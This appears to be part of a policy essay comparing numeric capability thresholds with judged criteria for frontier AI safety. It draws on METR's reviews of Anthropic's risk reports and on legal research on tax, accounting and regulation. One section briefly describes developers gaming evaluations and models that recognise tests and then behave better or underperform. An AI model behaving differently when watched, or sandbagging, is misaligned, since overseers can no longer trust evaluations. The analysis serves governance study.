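The practical consequences are hard to trace. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October filing, a delay of more than a month, before it decided it had met the threshold. That decision therefore can't be the only cause of the delay.

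### What outside reviewers have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

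METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported a contrary finding on 8 May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and its verdict stayed the same after it reviewed Anthropic's revised case. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high.

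In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the public version, Anthropic said only that the acceleration factor was below 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted by Brinsa).

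By late 2026, outside review had contradicted a developer at least twice, both times over the same threshold at Anthropic. METR could do this because Anthropic had given it unusual access, on terms that gave it some protection. METR takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

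METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

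The second reason is valid for this threshold, and it limits what outside review can achieve, because the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. That is still an improvement, since METR had less to gain from a favourable conclusion and reached a less favourable one.

It is unclear whether the review changed Anthropic's mind. Five days after METR published the review, the company announced that it had met the threshold, but three days before publication it had warned that this might be imminent.

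### Which way the bias runs

Both contrary findings suggest that Anthropic had been too confident that it was safe. Critics expect errors in this direction, which would make d negative in the worked example's formula and favour a fixed number. But two findings about one section of one company's reports are thin evidence, and they concern a threshold that is unusually hard to assess.

In the three decisions, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each took on burdens that a more lenient reading of the evidence would have spared them. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the risk reports would be worth much, was surprised by how much unflattering information Anthropic volunteered in the August report.

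A developer can also gain from calling its model dangerous, because the warning advertises the model's capability and may encourage laws that burden competitors. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic, whose shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines. The stock was also joining an index that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

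Where a company publishes a judgment may matter as much as the judge's character. Anthropic used a prospectus to announce that it had met the AI research threshold. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and companies are expected to list the risks they face. Its public August report, which gave the less candid figure, was not an offer to investors. The difference may be a coincidence, and the evidence had grown stronger by November. But a company that can be sued for understating a danger has a reason to interpret a vague criterion strictly.

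### Whether precise criteria help judges agree

Judges also differ for reasons other than bias. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers had seen much the same private evidence about the models of 15 July. According to Zinner, most of them leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, while METR as an organisation thought it plausible that they had. By early November, Ajeya Cotra of METR had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought it "looks like" Anthropic had crossed the threshold, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. The threshold does badly on the British government's test, which is that observers with the same information should agree.

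Research on nursing homes suggests that more precise wording can reduce agreement among inspectors. John Braithwaite, who favoured broad principles in tax law, studied nursing-home inspection in the 1980s and 1990s with Valerie Braithwaite and other colleagues. Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards on matters such as residents' privacy and whether a home was homelike, while American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements, plus state rules.

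The researchers tested agreement in Australia by having a second assessor rate about fifty nursing homes independently of the official inspectors. The two sets of overall scores had a correlation of more than 0.9, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly together. The Braithwaites' *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) reports that American inspectors agreed less.

They attributed the result to the length of the list. Nobody can check 500 requirements properly in a visit of a few days, so each inspector concentrates on a few favourites, and two inspectors can apply the rules correctly and still report different failings. A long list of precise rules therefore gives inspectors more discretion than it appears to. Australian inspectors could consider all 31 standards, and they discussed the ratings with one another and with the home's staff.

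The comparison is limited because the researchers did not run the same experiment in both countries, and relied mainly on observation and other people's studies for the American side. Inspectors in the two countries also differed in training and working habits, which may explain part of the gap. Overall scores can also correlate highly even when assessors disagree about particular standards or one is consistently stricter than the other.

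Inspectors can also agree with each other and be wrong. In 2016 inspectors found that Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia for older people with dementia and mental illness, met all 44 outcomes required by Australia's later accreditation scheme. They returned in 2017, after a family had complained about mistreatment, and found that it failed 15 of them. A royal commission on aged care recommended in 2021 that homes provide a fixed minimum of staff time. In October 2023 Australia, whose broad standards had impressed the Braithwaites, began requiring an average of at least 200 minutes of care per resident per day, a figure it later raised.

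The finding applies only partly to AI. The Braithwaites showed that a few broad standards can produce more agreement than hundreds of precise rules. A safety framework has only a handful of thresholds, so an assessor could easily consider them all. Developers are choosing between a few broad standards and a few precise rules, which the Braithwaites did not compare.

Their explanation of the Australian success is more relevant. Inspectors reached a common understanding by visiting many homes and talking about them, and none of them ran the homes. AI developers assess only their own models, so they have little chance to learn whether another company would judge the same evidence the same way. METR's reviews are the closest equivalent to the second assessor in the Australian study, but they cover very few decisions.

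### Embedded evaluators and annual audits

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and sees evidence as it comes in, which should shorten the delay that weakened METR's review. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026 as part of a plan to slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is the one step in the plan that Anthropic will take without waiting for the rest of the industry. McCandlish said METR's eleven weeks were separate from that programme but illustrated its value well, because reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

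No embedded evaluator appears to have published a finding against a developer by the end of 2026. The arrangement was only a few months old, so the lack of findings shows little about whether it works. Its value will depend on the terms, especially whether evaluators can publish a disagreement or halt anything while they investigate.

On 30 November, Anthropic committed that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The period is clear, but work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work that is. Someone inside the company who could inspect the research logs might settle within days whether a project is exempt, whereas an outsider would have to take the company's word for it.

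Illinois instead required annual audits by law. A developer can't stop these audits after an unwelcome finding, as it could with METR's reviews or Anthropic's evaluators. But Anthropic's wordings of its AI research threshold lasted only about five months on average, so an annual auditor might have to examine decisions made under two or three versions of the same criterion. As of late 2026, no audit under the Illinois law appears to have contradicted a developer.

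Suitable auditors may also be scarce. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* argues that an independent private market for such work does not yet exist, and that the government should provide the assurance at first. ARI adds that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so an audit can show that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework was adequate.

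The form of a threshold affects how much an audit can find. An auditor can check a reported test score by rerunning the test, but checking a decision under a judged criterion means weighing the evidence again. METR needed about 27 person-weeks to do that for one question at one company, and could conclude only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July. That is a useful warning to the public, but a regulator would find it hard to fine a company on that basis.

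## How people and firms behave under numbers and under judged criteria

The wording of a limit affects what people do before anyone checks on them. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. An inconsiderate neighbour can legally play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep, even if he could easily close the window. A ban on "unreasonable" noise would catch him, but under that ban other people would keep their neighbours awake because they sincerely thought their own noise was reasonable.

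Critics of numeric capability thresholds expect AI developers to go right up to the limit, while critics of judged criteria expect them to judge themselves too generously.

### Stopping just short of a number

Braithwaite described banks that keep inventing payments to escape each new tax definition. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the law professor David Weisbach explained why tax codes are especially prone to this. No code can deal separately with every possible transaction, so its drafters write rules for the common ones, and the rare ones are taxed however those rules happen to apply. In most areas of law this does little harm because rare events stay rare, but taxpayers choose their transactions. Once an adviser finds a rare transaction that the rules tax lightly, he sells it to clients and it becomes common. Weisbach concluded that a broad standard can keep a tax code simpler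 than precise rules can, since it leaves advisers less to plan around.

This changes Kaplow's calculation, which takes the number of cases as given. If the people bound by the law can produce a rare case on purpose, its frequency depends on the rule. In the worked example, d (the extra loss from mistakes under a numeric threshold) would then grow the longer the threshold stayed in force.

Korobkin adds that a number can influence people who have no wish to exploit it. Most people want to be good neighbours but don't know how much noise is too much. They can learn this from a 100-decibel limit, so some who played music at 110 will turn it down even if they never expect a fine. For the same reason, some who played it at 80 may decide that 99 is acceptable. In an AI company, a published limit of 50% on a biology test could make a careless team more careful, but could also lead a careful team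 to believe that 49% is safe.

### What vagueness does to care

A vague law can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each happens.

Let x be the amount of risk that a firm takes, B(x) its benefit from taking that risk, and L(x) the harm that other people can expect to suffer. The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk would benefit the firm exactly as much as it would harm everyone else. The firm doesn't know where a court will draw the line. Let F(x) be the chance that the court draws it below x, so that the firm is liable and must pay for all the harm. The firm then expects to gain

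B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Its incentive to take slightly more risk than x* is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*),

where L′ is the harm added by one more unit of risk and F′ is the resulting rise in the chance of liability. If the result is positive, the firm takes too much risk. If it is negative, the firm is too cautious.

The term with 1 − F(x*) reflects the chance of going unpunished. The term with F′(x*) reflects a benefit of caution that earlier deterrence theories mostly overlooked, which is that a firm that takes slightly less risk may escape liability altogether.

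Suppose, with invented figures, that at x* the expected harm is $4 million, one more unit of risk would add $1 million, and the chance of liability is 50%. If the law is so vague that the extra unit raises the chance of liability by only 5 percentage points, the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.3, and the firm takes too much risk. If the firm knows fairly well where the line is, so that the extra unit raises the chance by 25 points, the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, and the firm is too cautious. Mild vagueness can therefore lead firms to take more care than society needs, while extreme vagueness leads them to take too little.

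The size of the penalty also matters. If a court charges a fixed fine K instead of the full harm, the incentive to take more risk becomes L′(x*) − K × F′(x*). In the example with 25 points, the fine would have to be $4 million to give the firm the right incentive. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework, the firm would still take too much risk unless lawsuits, lost customers or embarrassment made up the difference.

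All of this assumes that somebody else applies the standard. A company that interprets its own criterion can mostly predict its own decisions, so both F(x*) and F′(x*) are close to zero. The incentive to take extra risk is then almost all of L′(x*), as if there were no law. Vagueness makes firms cautious only if they fear an outside judge, such as a court, a regulator or an evaluator who may publish a disagreement. Anthropic and OpenAI were cautious in May 2025 and August 2026 without much of that pressure, so the formula leaves out some of their motives, including their reputations and their own concern about the danger.

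Korobkin describes experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Both groups read the same facts, and each thought the facts favoured its own side. People subject to a vague law will similarly underestimate their chance of being liable, which makes them less careful than the formula predicts.

Hindsight has the opposite effect. People who know that an accident happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, and even trained judges find this hard to avoid. After a disaster, a court may therefore condemn precautions that were sensible at the time. A developer that expects this has reason to take more precautions than seem necessary, and to lobby for a numeric threshold that it can point to afterwards.

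Large companies tend to want clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why well-advised corporations will accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. Greater uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will reject what the company has done. It also raises the chance that the company has gone far beyond what the law requires, which earns it nothing. If AI developers think the same way, a government could get them to accept a stricter threshold by setting it as a definite number.

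A vague law can also become less effective as it ages. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, reducing uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, while the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still ambiguous. AI developers' staff could similarly weaken compliance if they learned from each decision which arguments their executives accept.

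### When the firm is large enough to sway the judge

A standard lets a regulator see what firms do before it decides what they must do, and a firm that knows this may act to mislead the regulator. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled this with banks. The regulator wants banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, but only each bank knows what this would cost it. Under a rule, the regulator has to guess the cost and fix a requirement. Under a standard such as "take due care", the banks act first, and the regulator infers their costs from what they do, then sets one requirement for all of them. Any bank that guessed the requirement too low has to pay to catch up.

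If there are many small banks, none of them can change the requirement by pretending, and the information is useful. In one of the paper's examples, extra capital is worth 0.5 to the public and costs some banks 0.1 and others 1. The regulator doesn't know what share of the banks have low costs. The best rule requires no extra capital, which gains nothing. The standard gains an average of 0.076 per bank, even after some banks pay to adjust.

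A single large bank can exploit a regulator that weighs costs and benefits. Suppose extra capital brings a benefit of 0.75, and holding it costs the bank 0.1 with a probability of 90% and 1 otherwise. A bank that starts without the capital would have to pay a further 0.7 to add it later. If the bank holds back, making it comply would cost at least 0.8 for a benefit of 0.75, so the regulator won't require it to, and the bank knows this. A rule announced beforehand requiring the capital would have produced an average net gain of 0.56.

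The same could happen with a frontier AI model. If a developer trains a model and signs up customers before it has built strong security, anyone who then weighs the model's benefits against its risks, as Anthropic's Risk Reports require, will find that stopping means giving up a great deal. A number fixed in advance stays the same even then, as long as whoever enforces it holds firm.

In Kotowski and colleagues' model, rules are not always the better way to regulate a single large firm. When changing course is moderately expensive, the firm may start out careful, and the regulator can let it scale back if its costs are truly high. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with a rule that excludes the lowest level of care from the start and a standard under which the regulator settles the rest later. But they assume perfect enforcement, so no firm in their model can get around a rule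 as Weisbach's taxpayers do.

People can influence rules earlier, while the rules are still being written. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, modelled a rulemaker who relies on the regulated parties for information and believes what they say. If each activity has its own rule, the person who carries on that activity lobbies hardest about it. He bears the whole cost of extra care but receives only a small share of the benefit, so his rule comes out too lax. If a single rule covers every activity, he weighs the cost of restraining himself against the benefit of restraining everyone else, and the bias disappears. But the single rule may fit any particular activity badly.

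Thresholds that a developer writes for itself are an extreme case of the tailored rule. When one number binds every developer, each has a reason to want it strict enough to hold back the others. This safeguard would be weaker if they all gained from a lax number.

### Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed

Montana has used both a judged criterion and a numeric speed limit on the same roads. When the United States repealed its national speed limit in December 1995, Montana went back to an older law that only required daytime drivers to be "reasonable and prudent". According to KMON, a local radio station, the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in December 1998 that the wording was too vague, and a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways took effect in May 1999.

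Montana's road deaths don't settle whether the vague law was dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* gives 215 deaths for 1995, the last year with a limit, then 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997 and at least 223 in 1998. The average for the three years without a limit was about 6% higher than the 1995 figure. A 6% difference from a single earlier year means little, because deaths rose by about a third between 1996 and 1997, when the law did not change.

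A researcher at a libertarian think tank cited a Montana State University study that found no major correlation between rising speeds and either deaths or accident rates per mile. Highway-safety campaigners disagreed with him. A highway patrol official also said that tourists were changing their holiday routes to drive through the state, which weakens the comparison because people who travel to Montana to drive fast show little about how residents respond to a vague law.

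The court cases are more informative. KMON reports that many drivers contested their speeding tickets by arguing that their cars were well maintained and that they were excellent drivers. These arguments reflect self-serving bias, or were at least convenient, and a numeric limit would have made them irrelevant. The writer Walter Kirn, quoted in Reason's *I Can't Drive 65*, recalls a benefit of the vague law. He drove "more consciously than I ever had" under it, and once the state posted 75 mph he treated that as a minimum. This is one man's recollection, but it matches what critics of numeric rules predict.

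### Transactions built around a number

Lease accounting offers evidence of how large, well-advised firms respond to a numeric threshold. From the late 1970s, an American company had to show a lease on its balance sheet, much as it would a debt, if the lease met any of several tests. One test was whether the payments were worth at least 90% of the price of the leased asset, such as a building or aircraft. Companies and their advisers wrote leases whose payments came to 89%, so investors saw less debt than the companies really had.

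The accounting authorities responded by widening the rule rather than asking for "reasonable" treatment of leases. Since 2019, listed companies have had to show nearly every lease longer than a year on their balance sheets. A rule is hardest to avoid when avoiding it means giving up what one wanted. Companies can still avoid this one with very short leases, but those are much less useful to a firm that needs a building for twenty years.

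Vague accounting rules did not stop manipulation either. For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002), Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients who had seemed to be manipulating their reported earnings, and collected 515 cases. Managers tended to design transactions to fit the accounting rule when it was precise, and to leave the transaction alone but stretch their judgment of how to report it when the rule was vague. Either way, auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the client had used the method that suited the rule. The cases came from a single firm, were recalled from memory, and include only the attempts that auditors noticed. Still, they suggest that changing how precise a rule is changes the method of manipulation more reliably than it prevents manipulation.

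### How developers could game a number

Training a model on a test's questions raises its score without necessarily making it more capable. When the test measures danger, a higher score brings in safeguards sooner, so the developer is tempted to lower the score instead. It could do that honestly by removing dangerous material from the training data, which would also make the model safer. Or it could teach the model to fail or refuse questions that look like the test, but then anyone who found another way to ask could still get the dangerous knowledge.

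Thresholds for safeguards have the opposite weakness, because the developer wants a good result. xAI's two published conditions were safeguard thresholds. A developer could train a model to be honest on questions like those in MASK and to refuse the restricted questions in the developer's own test set, while the model still lied or helped with restricted requests elsewhere.

Developers also choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking of chatbots, where it placed near the top. The version that the public could download ranked far lower. The ranking was not a safety test, but developers could make the same substitution under a safety threshold unless it specified which version must be tested.

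Low scores are easier to arrange than high ones. A team that wants a low score on a test of dangerous ability can give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools. The team may not feel that it is cheating, because testers could always have tried more. A fixed protocol limits this by prescribing how hard testers must try, but the protocol soon falls behind the best available methods.

The effect of a testing trigger also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Suppose a company must fully assess any model with at least four times the effective compute of the baseline, and each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. If the baseline is always the previous model, the trigger never applies. If it is the last model the company fully assessed, as in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the increases multiply and the fourth new model reaches the trigger, at about five times the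 baseline.

The models themselves may behave differently during a test. Researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behave better or perform worse when they do. Volkswagen deliberately built a similar flaw into millions of diesel cars. It admitted in 2015 that their software fully switched on the pollution controls only when it recognised the official emissions test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A fixed, published protocol is easier to recognise than an improvised one, which favours judges who can vary their methods. But the judges use many of the same tests, so an undetected difference in behaviour would mislead them too.

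### How developers could game a judged criterion

A developer that applies a judged criterion can choose which evidence to emphasise. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic acknowledged only in the private version that its pace of progress might already have doubled, so the public version would have left readers more reassured than the full evidence justified.

Small concessions can also add up, a danger that OpenAI's 2021 baseline guards against. A company might instead compare each new model with the last one it approved, and accept a 10% increase in the help it gives novices as too small to matter. After seven such increases, or little more than a year at six models a year, the help would have nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without the company approving any increase it considered meaningful. Even with a fixed baseline, a company could gradually change its mind about how much help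 is "meaningful".

A company can also postpone a conclusion by asking for more evidence, which sounds responsible. A criterion that requires the company to act only once it is convinced would reward this delay. Anthropic removed the advantage of waiting by applying stricter safeguards while it was in doubt.

### Which abuse outsiders can see

Korobkin argues that mistakes in applying a rule are more obvious than mistakes in applying a standard, and so easier to correct on appeal. The record in AI mostly fits this claim. Anyone could see that xAI had dropped its hacking thresholds, but METR needed access to Anthropic's private report to show that the public one understated the acceleration.

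Retraining a model to fail a test is harder to detect than changing a threshold, because the published score looks normal. Volkswagen's cheating software went undetected in official emissions tests for years, until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment and got very different results. Similarly, an outside tester with unpublished questions can check whether an AI model that fails the official test also fails a different one on the same subject.

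Noticing an abuse is useful only if somebody can object to it. Everyone in the business knew about leases set at 89%, just under the 90% accounting threshold, but the companies could answer that they had followed the rule. A company that stretched the word "meaningful" might escape notice for longer, but a reviewer who found out could say that it had broken its promise. Numeric thresholds are therefore more useful to journalists, rivals and customers, who see only what companies publish, while judged criteria are more useful to a reviewer who can see the evidence and has the authority to reject the company's reading of it. At present few people outside the companies have that access, and none of them can overrule a company's judgment under its own framework.

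### From drivers and accountants to AI developers

Montana's drivers resemble AI developers least. There were hundreds of thousands of them, none could influence what counted as prudent, and police officers who didn't work for them decided whether to stop them. The experiments Korobkin describes put individuals into invented lawsuits, whereas a company decides through committees, lawyers and engineers, who may correct one another's wishful thinking or may share it if they all hold stock in the company.

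The accounting evidence is closer to the AI case, since it concerns large firms with expert advisers and a lot of money at stake. But accountants must follow rules that others wrote, while an AI developer can mostly rewrite its own. A developer has little need to design a model to score just below a threshold when it can raise the threshold after the model exceeds it. Studies of avoidance therefore probably overstate how much developers will game voluntary thresholds, and they provide little evidence about how readily developers will abandon those thresholds.

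The leading AI companies are few enough that they may restrain one another without a court. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner describes diamond dealers who refuse to trade with anyone who has cheated. People who expect to deal with one another again can keep promises that no court enforces, because each can stop cooperating if another cheats. This works best if everyone can recognise cheating, which would be easier if the companies had agreed on a number rather than a phrase. They would still have to be willing to give up something, such as a joint project, to punish a cheat.

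Posner also treats burdensome customs as signals that people send to show that they are reliable partners. Sometimes unreliable people find it worthwhile to send the same signal, which makes it uninformative. This may have happened to safety frameworks. A company that published one in 2023 stood out, but once sixteen companies had promised to write one, a framework alone no longer distinguished careful companies from careless ones. A precise commitment that would be expensive to keep could still distinguish them, if outsiders could see whether the company kept it.

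As numeric thresholds enter the law, developers will no longer be able to rewrite them, so the evidence from tax and accounting will apply more directly. A company planning a training run of slightly more than 10^25 operations already has a reason to stop at slightly less, to avoid the European Union's extra duties. The European Commission can still impose those duties by designating the smaller model. That power works like the broad anti-abuse provisions in tax law, which let officials look past the form of a transaction when a taxpayer has arranged it to fall outside a rule.
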